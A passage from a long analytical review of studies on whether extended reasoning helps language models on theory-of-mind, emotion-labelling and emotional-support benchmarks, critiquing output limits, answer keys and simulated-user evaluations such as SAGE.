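Neither the paper nor its appendix explains how the researchers scored a response that stopped before giving an answer. Many studies count it as wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026), for example, marks an answer incorrect if it can't be parsed. If Gong and colleagues did the same, some of R1's "collapse" comes from unfinished responses.

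A limit of this size can reverse a result. The *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning model that answers questions about images. It scored 68.9% without thinking. With thinking, it scored 61.6% when the limit was 1,024 tokens, 67.7% at about 2,000, 72.3% at about 4,000 and 76.0% at about 16,000. Someone who tested it only at about 2,000 tokens would have concluded that thinking slightly hurt performance.

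Unfinished answers can only have lowered the scores in the table, and they would mostly have affected the reasoning models, which write more. This casts doubt on the comparisons in which reasoning lost, but not on those it won, which were all five on ToMBench and those for o3 and Qwen3-32B on Hi-ToM.

The same doubt applies to the study's best-known finding. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort, its accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest level to 69.3% at the highest. On ToMATO and ToMBench, effort made almost no difference. They conclude that complex questions trigger the failure, but complex questions also use the most tokens, so they are the most likely to hit an output limit. If the limit applied to o3, it could explain the whole drop only if the share of unanswered questions was about 15 percentage points higher at the highest effort than at the lowest. That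 is possible, since o3 got 31% of the questions wrong at the highest effort. The paper doesn't report the number of unfinished responses, which would settle the matter.

Other experiments with OpenAI's models do not show a general decline. Kim and colleagues found that moving from low to high reasoning effort raised o1's score on ParaphrasedToMi from 67.8% to 73.0%. On MMToM-QA, where the model infers what a person searching a home believes and is looking for, o3-mini's score rose from 55.0% to 71.5%, while o1's stayed at 76.5%. On the harder fourth-order questions that You and colleagues wrote, extended thinking tripled average accuracy compared with direct answers.

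### What happened when the researchers capped the thinking

Gong and colleagues could cap thinking directly in open models, forcing an answer when the model reached the limit. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM with a cap of 1,500 tokens, compared with 48.1% with unrestricted thinking.

A cap both shortens the reasoning and guarantees an answer, so this result doesn't prove that the later reasoning did the damage. If many of the original responses had stopped at 2,048 tokens with no answer, the cap would have improved the score even if the extra reasoning was harmless. The larger model's results suggest this explanation. Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM with a cap of 2,000 tokens, which hardly shortens the reasoning because it is only 48 tokens below the general output limit.

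The comparison with no thinking is more reliable because neither side has many unfinished answers. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% with thinking off, and allowing up to 1,500 tokens of thinking added almost 15 points. This is probably an overestimate, since the researchers tried several caps and reported the best one. Elsewhere in the paper, they give 1,000 tokens as the best cap for this model. The gain from reasoning is still large, although many readers will remember the study as evidence against reasoning.

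On ToMATO, Qwen3-32B scored 72.8% with thinking capped at 1,000 tokens, 71.4% with unrestricted thinking, and 73.2% with none. Forcing the model to answer recovered most of the loss, but the model still did no better than it had without thinking. ToMATO is the test most like real conversation, and thinking seems to have been close to useless for this model on it.

Asking for a chain of thought, a milder form of reasoning, also helped on Hi-ToM. When Gong and colleagues did this with the direct models, DeepSeek-V3 rose from 66.5% to 72.3% and Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, rose from 52.5% to 64.7%. The paper's main results list higher starting scores for both models, 69.4% and 58.6%, which would halve the gains. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

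### Choosing from a list of options

The second problem that Gong and colleagues describe is option matching, where a model starts from the answer options and looks for reasons to pick one, instead of working out the answer from the story and then finding it in the list.

In the earlier question about where Tom thinks Priya will look for her keys, a model could follow what Tom saw and arrive at the drawer. Or it could go through the options one by one, reasoning that the answer might be the bowl because the keys are there, that it might be the drawer because the drawer is also in the story, and that the story never mentions a shelf. This second approach gives the model a reason to consider every object in the story, including the wrong ones. Hi-ToM offers 15 options per question. Gong and colleagues print one story, about a green pepper, in which 12 of the 15 containers listed as options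 never appear.

To test the effect, they removed the answer options from Hi-ToM and had the models name the location themselves. This raised scores when the models reasoned, from 54.9% to 69.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 48.1% to 62.9% for Qwen3-8B. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B fell from 55.7% to 51.0%, so the options had helped it only when it answered directly.

Option matching is one explanation. The output limit is another, because a model that no longer goes through 15 containers needs fewer tokens and is more likely to finish. The researchers show a reasoning chain in which a model jumps between options looking for support, and a much more orderly one for the same question without options, but they do not report how often this happens. Whichever explanation is right, thinking beat not thinking by about 12 points when there were no options.

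Answer options don't always hurt models that reason. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy rose by 58 points when You and colleagues gave it seven options on their own test.

Gong and colleagues also checked the failed reasoning chains for other mistakes and sorted them into five types. In one, the model treats a character's claim as a fact that everyone now knows. In another, it mistakes the scene for a familiar kind of situation, for example by treating an ordinary exchange of information as a negotiation and concluding that one speaker must be wary. A chatbot could make both mistakes with the message about the wedding. It might assume that the mother passed on the news because the user asked her to, or that six weeks of silence must be a punishment.

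### Slow-to-Fast and Think-to-Match

The researchers then built two methods that intervene while a model is thinking. They tested them on Qwen3 models and on R1-Distill models, which are smaller models trained on R1's output.

Slow-to-Fast uses the word "wait" as a sign that the model is repeating earlier reasoning. When the model is about to write the word a third time in its chain of thought, a program instead inserts a fixed sentence that pushes it to stop thinking and answer.

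This raised R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on Hi-ToM from 57.1% to 70.1% and Qwen3-8B's from 48.1% to 55.7%. Two smaller R1-Distill models gained 4 to 6 points, and Qwen3-32B gained almost nothing. On ToMATO, only Qwen3-8B improved by more than 2 points. On ToMBench, four of the five models' scores changed by less than half a point, and the fifth model lost 3 points.

Again, forcing an answer could explain much of this. On Hi-ToM, the method did no better for Qwen3-8B than turning thinking off, which gives 55.8%, and much worse than the plain cap of 1,500 tokens. Counting "wait" seems to be a poor way to find the right moment to stop.

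Think-to-Match adds a step against option matching:

1. The model receives the story and the question, but not the options, and begins to think.
2. The program waits until the model is about to write its third "wait" or to finish thinking on its own.
3. It then inserts the sentence "Now I need to choose an answer based on my intuition", followed by the options.
4. The model picks the option closest to what it has worked out.

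Having the model think without the answer options improved scores on Hi-ToM, where the answer is always a container named in the story. It did not help on ToMATO or ToMBench, and two ToMBench stories show why. In one, two girls are watching other children play, and one smiles at the other. The model guessed that the smile signaled agreement to go to the park, which was not among the four options. In the other, a manager nods to an employee whose review form he has just read. The model interpreted the nod as support and encouragement, then tried to guess the missing options and wrote out four of its own.

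Gong and colleagues draw a lesson about test design from these failures. A model can score well on multiple-choice questions by matching, but open-ended questions have many reasonable answers, and nobody knows how to mark them. Chatbots normally face open-ended questions. The user whose sister has not replied for six weeks does not give the chatbot a list of explanations to choose from.

### Length by itself is a poor guide

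Even without an output limit, the link between long chains of reasoning and wrong answers would be weak evidence of harm, because models think longer about harder questions. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tested ten models as agents operating a computer, found that those using more reasoning tokens completed fewer tasks, with a correlation of about −0.7. But when the researchers raised each model's effort separately, five improved, four stayed the same and only Gemini 3.5 Flash got worse, falling from 13.5% to 3.0%. It got stuck in loops, and in 92% of its failures it had used up the 20 steps the test allowed.

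Raising reasoning effort can also have opposite effects on two models in the same test. In *CaveBench* (2026), models reconstruct a sequence of six physical events. When effort went from medium to high, the share of sequences that GPT-6.1 Sol got fully correct rose from 67% to 74%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's share fell from 21.5% to 8%. Gemini's reasoning chains grew by only 9%, so length is unlikely to have caused the drop.

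On questions about beliefs, the evidence linking longer answers to errors is inconsistent. Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers were longer than right ones on ParaphrasedToMi, but not on MMToM-QA. They also found that DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on ParaphrasedToMi contained an average of 9.7 separate lines of thought, compared with 6.2 in its right answers. On MMToM-QA, the averages were 6.8 and 6.5.

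The content of a model's reasoning matters more than its length. Lei and colleagues compared several prompting methods on Hi-ToM. With GPT-5.4, an ordinary chain of thought used about 600 tokens per question and scored 77.8%, while their RecToM method used 6,600 tokens and scored 100%. With Gemini 3, an ordinary chain of thought used 1,100 tokens and scored 92.3%, while a rival method that tracks which moments each character witnessed used 7,500 tokens and scored 87.8%. A model can therefore write ten times as much and solve a test on which long reasoning supposedly lowers scores, as long as the text records who saw what.

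### Right answers that models reach and then lose

None of this rules out overthinking. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for it directly by checking whether a model had reached the right answer before ending on a wrong one. They split each chain of thought at its line breaks and, after each piece, added a sentence that made the model answer immediately. If the model was right at some point but wrong at the end, they called it harmful overthinking. If it was right and stayed right, the rest of the chain was merely wordy.

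Most of the tests involve images, but two use only text. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 scored 37.0% without reasoning and 55.8% with it. It would have scored 77.9% if it had stopped each time at its first right answer. On competition mathematics problems, the three figures were 25.0%, 58.3% and 91.7%. Reasoning helped the model a great deal on both tests, but the model also abandoned some right answers while reasoning, even in mathematics.

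The highest figures can't be achieved in practice, because knowing when to stop requires the answer key. They are also somewhat inflated. GPQA has four options per question, and Qwen3's chains had about 125 pieces on average, so a model that keeps changing its answer will land on the right option at some point by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24%), where lucky guesses should be rarer, than on multiple-choice questions (11%). This is a fair point, but the two groups contain different questions, and the ones without options may be harder. The higher rate without options is also hard to reconcile with Gong and colleagues' finding that removing the options helped.

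Stopping a model once its answer has settled can lower accuracy, because the model may have been about to correct that answer. When Caldarella and colleagues ended each chain of reasoning after the answer had stayed the same for five steps, the reasoning became half as long, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. The share of questions on which the model found the right answer and then lost it rose from 10.1% to 18.4%.

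A right answer might also disappear at a higher setting simply by chance. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models at several effort levels on science, mathematics and programming. The models usually solved more tasks at higher effort, but they also failed some they had solved at lower effort. On 89 tasks in a computer terminal, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 at high effort and 73 at extra high, where it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. Each of those scores comes from a single run. When the researchers ran another programming test four times, such reversals were about as common as would be expected by chance.

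On fourth-order Hi-ToM questions, Qwen3-32B solved 58 both with and without thinking, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. Gong and colleagues take this as a sign that the two modes have complementary strengths, so a system able to choose between them would beat both. Some of the difference may reflect such strengths, but two imperfect attempts at the same hard questions will always succeed on partly different ones. With only one answer per question in each mode, we can't separate a difference in strengths from luck.

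### Can models judge how much to think?

If the best amount of thinking varies from question to question, models should ideally choose it themselves, but test results so far are discouraging. When Sun and colleagues let models pick an effort level after reading the task description, the models' choices had no consistent advantage over random ones.

A cruder policy worked better. It starts at the lowest effort and moves to the highest only if a program finds that the first attempt failed. On the terminal tasks, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 83.0% to 88.6% and cost 17% less than always using the highest effort. The comparison favors the policy, because it gets a second attempt and the fixed setting doesn't. The policy also needs a program that can reliably tell whether an attempt failed, and no program can do that for a message to an estranged sister.

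Models also struggle to divide their thinking among several questions. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models mathematics exams in which 5, 10 or 20 questions shared one budget of reasoning tokens. Each question's point value was shown, and the models could answer in any order. A sensible candidate would skip a question that needed many tokens but was worth only two points. The models mostly worked from top to bottom, used fewer tokens on later questions and almost completely ignored the points. In the five models that the researchers ran themselves, the share of questions that received any serious work fell from 80% on the shortest exams to 40% on the longest. Telling the models to plan spread the effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions. The same pattern appeared with code.

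Personal messages also often contain several problems of unequal importance. Someone might ask about a hotel refund first and mention near the end that they have stopped sleeping. Fan and colleagues' results are a reason to test whether the later problem gets less thought, though a message of a few lines uses far less of the thinking budget than a 20-question exam.

### Learning when to think in a conversation

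Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents*, trained models to choose how deeply to think before each turn of a conversation. They used SOTOPIA, a set of simulated scenes in which two models play characters with private goals, such as agreeing on a price or repairing a friendship. GPT-4o scores how far each character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10, and also scores six other dimensions, including the characters' relationship.

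Existing reasoning models did poorly in these scenes. When each model played both characters in the harder scenes, GPT-4o scored 6.97 for goals, compared with 5.86 for DeepSeek-R1 and 5.69 for o1. Wang and colleagues found that the reasoning models lost sight of the goal, ignored earlier turns and repeated themselves without making progress. The gap depends heavily on the partner, though, as o1 scored 6.65 when GPT-4o played the other character. GPT-4o was also the judge, which may have given it an advantage.

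The method gives a model four modes of thinking. In the first, it replies immediately. In the second, it considers what the other person intends and what style suits its character. The third adds the history of the conversation, its own goal, an assessment of the situation and a strategy. In the fourth, it proposes several strategies, predicts how each would turn out and combines the results. The model first learns the modes from examples written by a stronger model, then learns when to use each one through reinforcement learning.

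In that second stage, the model makes a group of attempts at the same turn. An attempt earns more reward if a judge finds that the reply brought the character closer to its goal, and less if the reply is too long. To the usual comparison of each attempt with the group's average, Wang and colleagues add a comparison between modes:

*A*(mode) = (average reward of the mode − mean of these averages) / their standard deviation

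If the four modes average rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.7, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the first two modes get −1 and the last two get +1. Training then makes the deeper modes more likely in similar situations. If all attempts receive the same reward, a different term is used instead, which favours the modes that used fewer tokens. Without the comparison between modes, the models came to use the deepest mode for nearly everything.

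The researchers also trained versions of a small Qwen2.5 model that could each use only one mode, to see what each mode contributed. The scores are for the harder scenes.

| Mode | Goal (0–10) | Average of all seven dimensions | Tokens per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, immediate reply | 7.08 | 3.40 | 101 |
| 2, intention and style | 7.28 | 2.80 | 572 |
| 3, strategy | 7.43 | 3.12 | 736 |
| 4, imagined outcomes | 7.62 | 3.31 | 972 |
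| Model chooses | 7.85 | 3.54 | 647 |

Deeper thinking helped the characters get what they wanted. The model that chose its own mode did best, and it used a third fewer tokens than the one that always used the deepest mode. It chose the deepest mode in 53% of the first four turns, when little was settled, and by turns 14 to 20 it replied immediately half the time. On goals, relationships and material benefits, three human annotators also preferred its conversations to those of the version trained without the comparison between modes.

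Only the goal score rose with the depth of thought, although Wang and colleagues say that performance did. On the average of all seven dimensions, the model that replied immediately beat all three that always reasoned. Those three had higher goal scores, so they must have scored lower on other dimensions. Only the model that could choose when to think improved on both measures.

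## Reading emotions and intentions from text

Unlike a false-belief story, the message about the missed wedding doesn't contain enough information to determine the correct answer. A model's score on an emotion test therefore depends on whose reading of the text counts as correct.

### Where the answer keys come from

Usually, several annotators read each text and pick labels from a list, and the majority choice counts as correct. GoEmotions, a widely used collection of Reddit comments, has 27 emotion labels. Suppose three of five annotators label the wedding message "sadness" and two label it "annoyance". The correct answer is then "sadness", and a model that answers "annoyance" gets no more credit than one that answers "joy".

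A common measure of agreement between two annotators is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by guessing:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If raters agree on 70% of four-option questions and would agree on 25% by guessing, kappa is (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 0.6. Perfect agreement gives 1.

Models agree with people less on texts that people interpret differently from one another. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with a held-out human annotator. In the more reliable of its labelling studies, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) follows newer work that treats disagreement among annotators as a real difference in interpretation, whereas researchers traditionally treated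 it as noise.

Another option is to take the answer key from the writers themselves. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) compared models' answers with emotions that writers had disclosed. Without worked examples, no model exceeded 40% on either of its accuracy measures. This kind of key is closer to what a chatbot needs to identify, but it may include feelings that the writer never put into the text.

### Thinking on and off in PERSO

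The most direct test of thinking on these tasks comes from Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues (2026), in *PERSO*. They chose 200 threads from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Each thread contains one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't.

The model gets the opening post and one of the replies, then predicts the belief, emotion and intention in the poster's hidden next response by choosing among four options. With two replies per thread, this makes 400 questions of each kind. In a separate behaviour task, the model gets both replies and picks the one that earned the delta.

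The table shows the Qwen-3.5 models, whose names give their size in billions of weights.

| Accuracy (%), thinking off → on | Belief | Emotion | Intention | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5 4B | 66.0 → 63.5 | 25.25 → 25.0 | 60.75 → 60.5 | 64.0 → 66.5 |
| Qwen-3.5 35B | 71.75 → 69.75 | 35.75 → 41.25 | 73.75 → 66.5 | 75.0 → 73.0 |
| Qwen-3.5 397B | 80.5 → 79.0 | 41.0 → 48.75 | 75.0 → 74.5 | 76.0 → 73.0 |

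Most of these changes could easily be due to chance. The losses on belief were 6 to 10 questions out of 400, and the changes on behaviour were 4 to 6 pairs out of 200. However, belief scores fell in all three models, which slightly suggests a real effect.

Thinking produced larger gains on emotion, where the largest model answered 31 more questions correctly and the 35B model 22 more. The smallest model scored no better than random guessing with or without thinking. On intention, the 35B model answered 29 fewer questions correctly with thinking, but the other two answered only one or two fewer, so the large drop may be specific to that model.

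The answer key for emotion is also the least certain. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the answers after reading the poster's actual response, and three computer science students checked a tenth of them. Even though the students also saw that response, any two of them chose the same emotion only 70% to 75% of the time. Their average kappa was 0.62 for emotion, 0.71 for intention and 0.91 for belief.

An example in the instructions to Gemini shows how loose the emotion labels are. For a person who insists that Reddit and Twitter are essentially the same, the instructions list "Resolute" as a good answer and "Frustrated and annoyed that the persuader is not understanding" as too specific, though many readers would accept either.

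### Are implicit cues the reason?

Zamani and colleagues suggest that thinking helps with reading emotions because the cues are subtle and implicit. They argue that beliefs tend to be stated more openly, so thinking about them adds complexity without making anything clearer.

This explanation doesn't fit their own results very well. The annotators agreed less about intentions than about beliefs, which suggests that intentions are harder to infer from the text. The right answers about intentions also had little in common with the wording of the conversation. In 49% of those questions, a program that measures similarity of meaning ranked the right answer least similar to the conversation of the four options. If thinking helped with implicit cues, it should have helped here, but it didn't improve any of the three models' intention scores.

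The explanation also fits badly with false-belief stories, where reasoning helps a great deal even though the text states the relevant facts openly.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Task Complexity Matters*, propose a different explanation, that thinking helps when there are many labels to choose from. They tested seven models with thinking on and off. The models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, rated product reviews on a five-point scale, and chose among the 27 emotions of GoEmotions.

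On GoEmotions, thinking helped six of the seven models. Without examples in the prompt, it raised F1, a measure that penalises both missed and false labels, by an average of 4.3 points. Magistral, Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, gained the most, rising from 22.0 to 38.0. On the five-point scale, the effects ranged from a loss of 10.2 points to a gain of 12.2. On film reviews, thinking changed scores by about 2 points in either direction.

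The paper's abstract reports a much larger harm on two-way choices, up to 19.9 points. That figure compares DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, two separately trained models, and both reached 99.3 once the prompt included examples. The large loss therefore isn't evidence that thinking harms simple judgements.

Huang and Wang read the models' outputs and describe how thinking can still go wrong on an easy text. Given a clearly positive film review, a model may reason at length about a complaint over a subplot and occasionally classify the review incorrectly. When the model has to choose among 27 emotions, the same weighing of details helps it tell disappointment from sadness.

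However, the number of labels can't explain the differences in PERSO, where every belief, emotion and intention question has four options. Difficulty may be a better explanation for both studies. Emotion questions were by far the hardest in PERSO, and GoEmotions was by far the hardest of the three datasets in the other study. First guesses on both were often wrong, so the models had more to correct on a second look. The models that gained nothing were among the smallest and may have been too weak to improve on their first guesses. But neither study varied difficulty on its own, so this explanation remains a guess.

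The gains may also be limited to text. *MER-R1* (2026), which studies models that combine several kinds of input to recognise emotions, describes a "thinking paradox" in which quick answers can beat reasoned ones.

### When a chain of thought restates a first impression

Earlier results were less favorable to reasoning on subjective questions. *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think* (Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues, 2024) tested chain-of-thought prompting on six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o mini. The models labelled 100 comments from GoEmotions, using seven groups of emotions, and 100 texts from a collection about moral themes such as care, loyalty and authority.

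Each prompt contained 5 or 15 labeled example texts, each with reasoning written by an expert. The reasoning made the smallest model much better at labeling emotions but did little for the best models. It did not improve the labeling of moral themes.

To find out why, the researchers scrambled the examples, pairing each text with labels and reasoning that belonged to other texts. A model that was learning from the examples should have changed its answers. The smaller models changed theirs when the reasoning was scrambled, but the larger ones mostly didn't. The larger models' normal answers were closer to their answers to the scrambled prompts than to the annotators' labels.

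Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that the larger models relied on their priors, the answers they would have given without the examples. If a model's prior is that the wedding message expresses sadness, it will argue sensibly for sadness even when the examples show that these annotators would label it annoyance.

On emotions, the researchers judged 95% of GPT-4o mini's chains of thought reasonable when it was given proper examples, and still judged 89% reasonable when the examples were scrambled. So a plausible explanation is poor evidence that the model used the examples.

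The comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a model that answers questions about the same texts twice will tend to give similar answers. Even a careful human reader might agree with their own earlier answers more often than with a disputed answer key. The study shows that the examples had little influence, but it can't show that reasoning never changes a model's first impression.

Results from trained reasoning models are more encouraging. Huang and Wang's gains on GoEmotions contradict the broad claim that reasoning doesn't help with subjective labels. Their models also seem to have learned something from examples while thinking. Magistral went from 38.0 without examples to 43.7 at best with them, and Qwen3-32B from 41.6 to 45.9. These gains are somewhat inflated, since Huang and Wang varied the number of examples and reported the best result. They also didn't scramble the examples,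 so newer models may still rely heavily on their priors.

### When people split 60/40

All these scores are based on one right label per text. Suppose ten people judge whether the wedding message expresses anger, and six say yes. After reasoning, a model answers "yes" and predicts that 100% of people would agree. It has the majority label right, but its estimate of the share who would say yes is off by |0.6 − 1.0| = 0.4. A model that predicted 70% would be off by only 0.1.

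Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, averaged this gap over many texts. They compared models from the DeepSeek-R1 family with ordinary models built on the same base models, at five sizes. Each model estimated what percentage of annotators would say yes to each of five questions. Three questions used GoEmotions and asked whether a comment expresses a positive, negative or ambiguous emotion. The other two were about hate speech and about which of two chatbot replies is more helpful.

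For each question, the study used 200 texts on which between a third and a half of the annotators disagreed with the majority. The table shows the average gaps on the emotion questions when the prompt contained no examples.

| Average gap (lower is better) | Positive | Negative | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models, direct answer | 0.294 | 0.279 | 0.223 |
| Ordinary models, chain of thought | 0.237 | 0.217 | 0.193 |
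| DeepSeek-R1 family | 0.260 | 0.261 | 0.246 |

Prompting the ordinary models to use a chain of thought helped them on all three questions. The R1 family did worse than these prompted models on all three, but on positive and negative emotions it did better than ordinary models that answered directly. When the prompt included examples, the R1 family came last on all three questions. Across all five questions, it did better in only 18% of its matched comparisons with ordinary models on these divided texts.

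None of the models did well. The true share of "yes" answers was always between a third and two thirds, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 0.17. Every average error in the table is larger than that. Such a program would be useless on texts where people agree, but the comparison shows how badly the models underestimated disagreement or misjudged which side had the majority.

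Ni and colleagues also made the reasoning models think longer by inserting the word "Wait" in place of the marker that ends their thinking. The longer thinking made no reliable difference on texts that people disagreed about. On randomly chosen texts, where people agree more often, it reduced the gap in most comparisons. The R1 family was already about as good as the ordinary models on those texts.

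To find a cause, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 made different predictions. In 85% of them, R1 focused on the written guidelines for annotators and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way. V3 put more weight on people's different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suspect that training with verifiable rewards, which usually accepts only one right answer, encourages R1's approach.

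The evidence against that kind of training is weaker than it looks. Four of the five reasoning models were smaller models trained to imitate R1's output, so they never went through R1's reinforcement learning. R1 and V3 also differ in much more than the use of verifiable rewards. The results are a good reason not to use R1-style models to predict disagreement, but they don't show what went wrong in training.

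How researchers ask for a prediction also affects its accuracy. In 98% of comparisons on the divided texts, asking for a percentage beat asking ten times for the most likely label and counting the answers. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B reason about a reply and predict how sarcastic people would rate it on a six-point scale. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.00 point, and averaging ten separate predictions for each reply reduced the error to 0.91.

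They also tried a method that works well in mathematics. A second model graded every step of the ten chains of thought, and the researchers kept the prediction whose chain had the best grades. This gave an error of 1.01, no better than a single attempt. Using the answer key to pick the best of the ten predictions would have reduced the error to 0.51, so grading the steps missed much better predictions. One likely reason is that every step can be sound both in an argument that most people will hear sarcasm and in an argument that most people will take the remark literally.

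### Hidden feelings and unspoken reasons

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACET, a test that separates emotions people express openly from those they hide. Psychologists wrote or revised the scenarios and agreed on the answers. Models chose from a list of 62 emotions.

In one scenario, Mary finds out that her husband has been deleting his chats with an ex-girlfriend. After he brushes her off, she says, "You guys are chatting so happily, do you want me to avoid it?" The experts' answer is that she feels dissatisfaction and anger, although her words, taken literally, are a considerate offer.

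All nine models did worse on hidden emotions than on open ones. In English, GPT-5 scored 60.3% on open emotions but 31.9% on hidden ones, where no model exceeded 38.3%. Models often mistook resistance for hurt. In one example, a senior colleague calls a proposal "immature" without saying why, and the proposal's author asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labeled the author's emotion "grievance", while the experts labeled it "aversion/dissatisfaction".

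The drop was much smaller in Chinese, where GPT-5 went from 66.9% to 57.6%. Lv and colleagues chose the emotion labels to suit Chinese, so some of the difficulty in English may come from the translation, even though they checked it by translating it back. Scoring is also strict, since a near-synonym from the list of 62 counts as wrong. The models date from 2025. The study compares them with one another but doesn't test the same model with thinking on and off, so it can't show whether reasoning helps uncover hidden emotions.

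Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ThoughtTrace*, tested newer models against what people said they were thinking. They had 1,058 people chat with AI models about tasks they chose and privately note why they sent a message or how they felt about a reply. In one conversation, a user's request for help preparing for a trip looks routine, but their note shows that they are anxious and have rarely travelled abroad.

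GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then tried to guess these thoughts from the conversation. Another model scored each guess from 1 to 5. A score of 3 means the guess captured part of the thought but missed the core. The average scores were 2.93 for users' reasons and 2.54 for their reactions.

Models may have scored low on reactions partly because the prompt asked them to identify where and why the user was satisfied or dissatisfied. But 72% of reactions were plain approval, such as "Perfect", so a detailed guess would often have included things the user never thought. The prompt also asked for a single sentence with no explanation, and Jin and colleagues did not compare thinking modes.

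More thinking might help a model notice the edge in Mary's question, because the clues are in the conversation, but it can't reveal a motive that the conversation gives no sign of. As Jin and colleagues point out, several reasons or reactions often fit the same conversation equally well, and the right one depends on circumstances the model can't see. When they gave the models the users' private notes, the models' average score for predicting what each user would write next rose from 21.6 to 30.6 out of 100. The user who missed the wedding may be angrier with the mother than with the sister, but a model can't work that out from the message and would have to ask.

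## Emotional support conversations

In a conversation, a chatbot can ask whether the user who missed the wedding is angrier with the mother or the sister, and a good second reply can make up for a clumsy first one. Testing this requires someone to talk to the chatbot. Recruiting distressed people to talk to dozens of models would be slow and ethically awkward, so many researchers use a simulated user. These experiments mostly find that thinking before replying helps, but their designs make it hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the thinking.

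### How the SAGE test works

*Sentient Agent as a Judge* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2025) introduced SAGE, a test in which a chatbot talks with simulated users. Each user has a persona, a detailed background story, a general goal for the conversation, and a hidden intention, which is something they want from the chatbot but must not reveal. Across the eight hidden intentions, some users want advice or an explanation of why other people acted as they did, while others want the chatbot to listen, praise something they did, or agree that they were not at fault.

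Suppose the user who missed the wedding were one of these characters, and the chatbot asked, "Could you have rung your sister yourself instead of leaving it to your mum?" The user would welcome the question if their hidden intention were to reflect on their own part in the problem, but would resent it if they wanted to hear that they did nothing wrong.

After each reply from the chatbot, the simulator goes through the same steps:

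1. It works out what the chatbot was trying to express.
2. It compares this with the hidden intention.
3. It writes the person's private thoughts and feelings about the reply.
4. It raises or lowers an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
5. It writes the person's next message in a mood that fits the new score.

If the score reaches 100, the person thanks the chatbot and says goodbye. If it falls below 10, they give up and leave. A model's overall result is its average final score over 100 conversations.

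In one example, a simulated user with a score of 40 said they had been going to lots of events but always felt that something was missing. GPT-4o suggested that they might be looking for a deeper connection and asked what was missing, which raised the score to 50. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the feeling to a missing link in its knowledge base, and the score fell to 30. OpenAI's o3 listed four "gaps" that might explain the feeling and several exercises to try, which raised the score to 45. The simulator therefore doesn't always penalise a long, list-like answer.

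### How far to trust a simulated user

Zhang and colleagues report that the emotion score correlates at 0.82 with a questionnaire that psychologists use to assess relationships, especially in counselling, and at 0.79 with ratings of the conversations. Neither figure is independent evidence, and both mainly show that DeepSeek-V3's own assessments are consistent with each other. DeepSeek-V3 played the user, wrote the user's private thoughts and set the emotion score, then used those thoughts to fill in the questionnaire. It also rated the conversations.

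A comparison with human judgments is more informative. Four annotators, given the same information as the simulator, judged whether the score should go up or down at 100 points in the conversations. The simulator matched the majority 90% of the time, which is good evidence that it follows its script sensibly. But the annotators judged only the direction of the change, and they were predicting how a fictional character would feel.

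The researchers also had other models play the user. The tested models ranked similarly, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.94, but their average score was 46.5 with DeepSeek-V3 as the user and 64.8 with GPT-4o. GPT-4o was more easily satisfied by general reassurance such as "Everything will be fine!" A score of 70 therefore means little unless the reader knows which model played the user.

The deeper limitation is that a simulated reaction is a model's guess about how a person would react. Jin and colleagues found that models were poor at guessing what real users privately thought of a reply. The simulation also ends with the conversation, so it can't show whether the advice made things worse a week later. Some of the scripts also reward sycophancy. In 11 of the 100 conversations, the user wants to hear that they were not at fault, and the score depends on whether the chatbot satisfies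 that wish.

Later tests divide the simulator's work. *EMPA* (2026) uses separate agents to play the user and to judge the conversation, while *EmoHarbor* (2026) uses separate agents for the user's thoughts, the user's words and the evaluation. In *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026), a script instead of a judge calculates how much the user may reveal at each point. These designs make scores easier to trace, but a language model still plays the user. SAGE remains in use, for example in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). SAGE's conversations are in Chinese, as *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) notes, so its results may not fully apply to other languages.

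### Why GPT-4o beat o3

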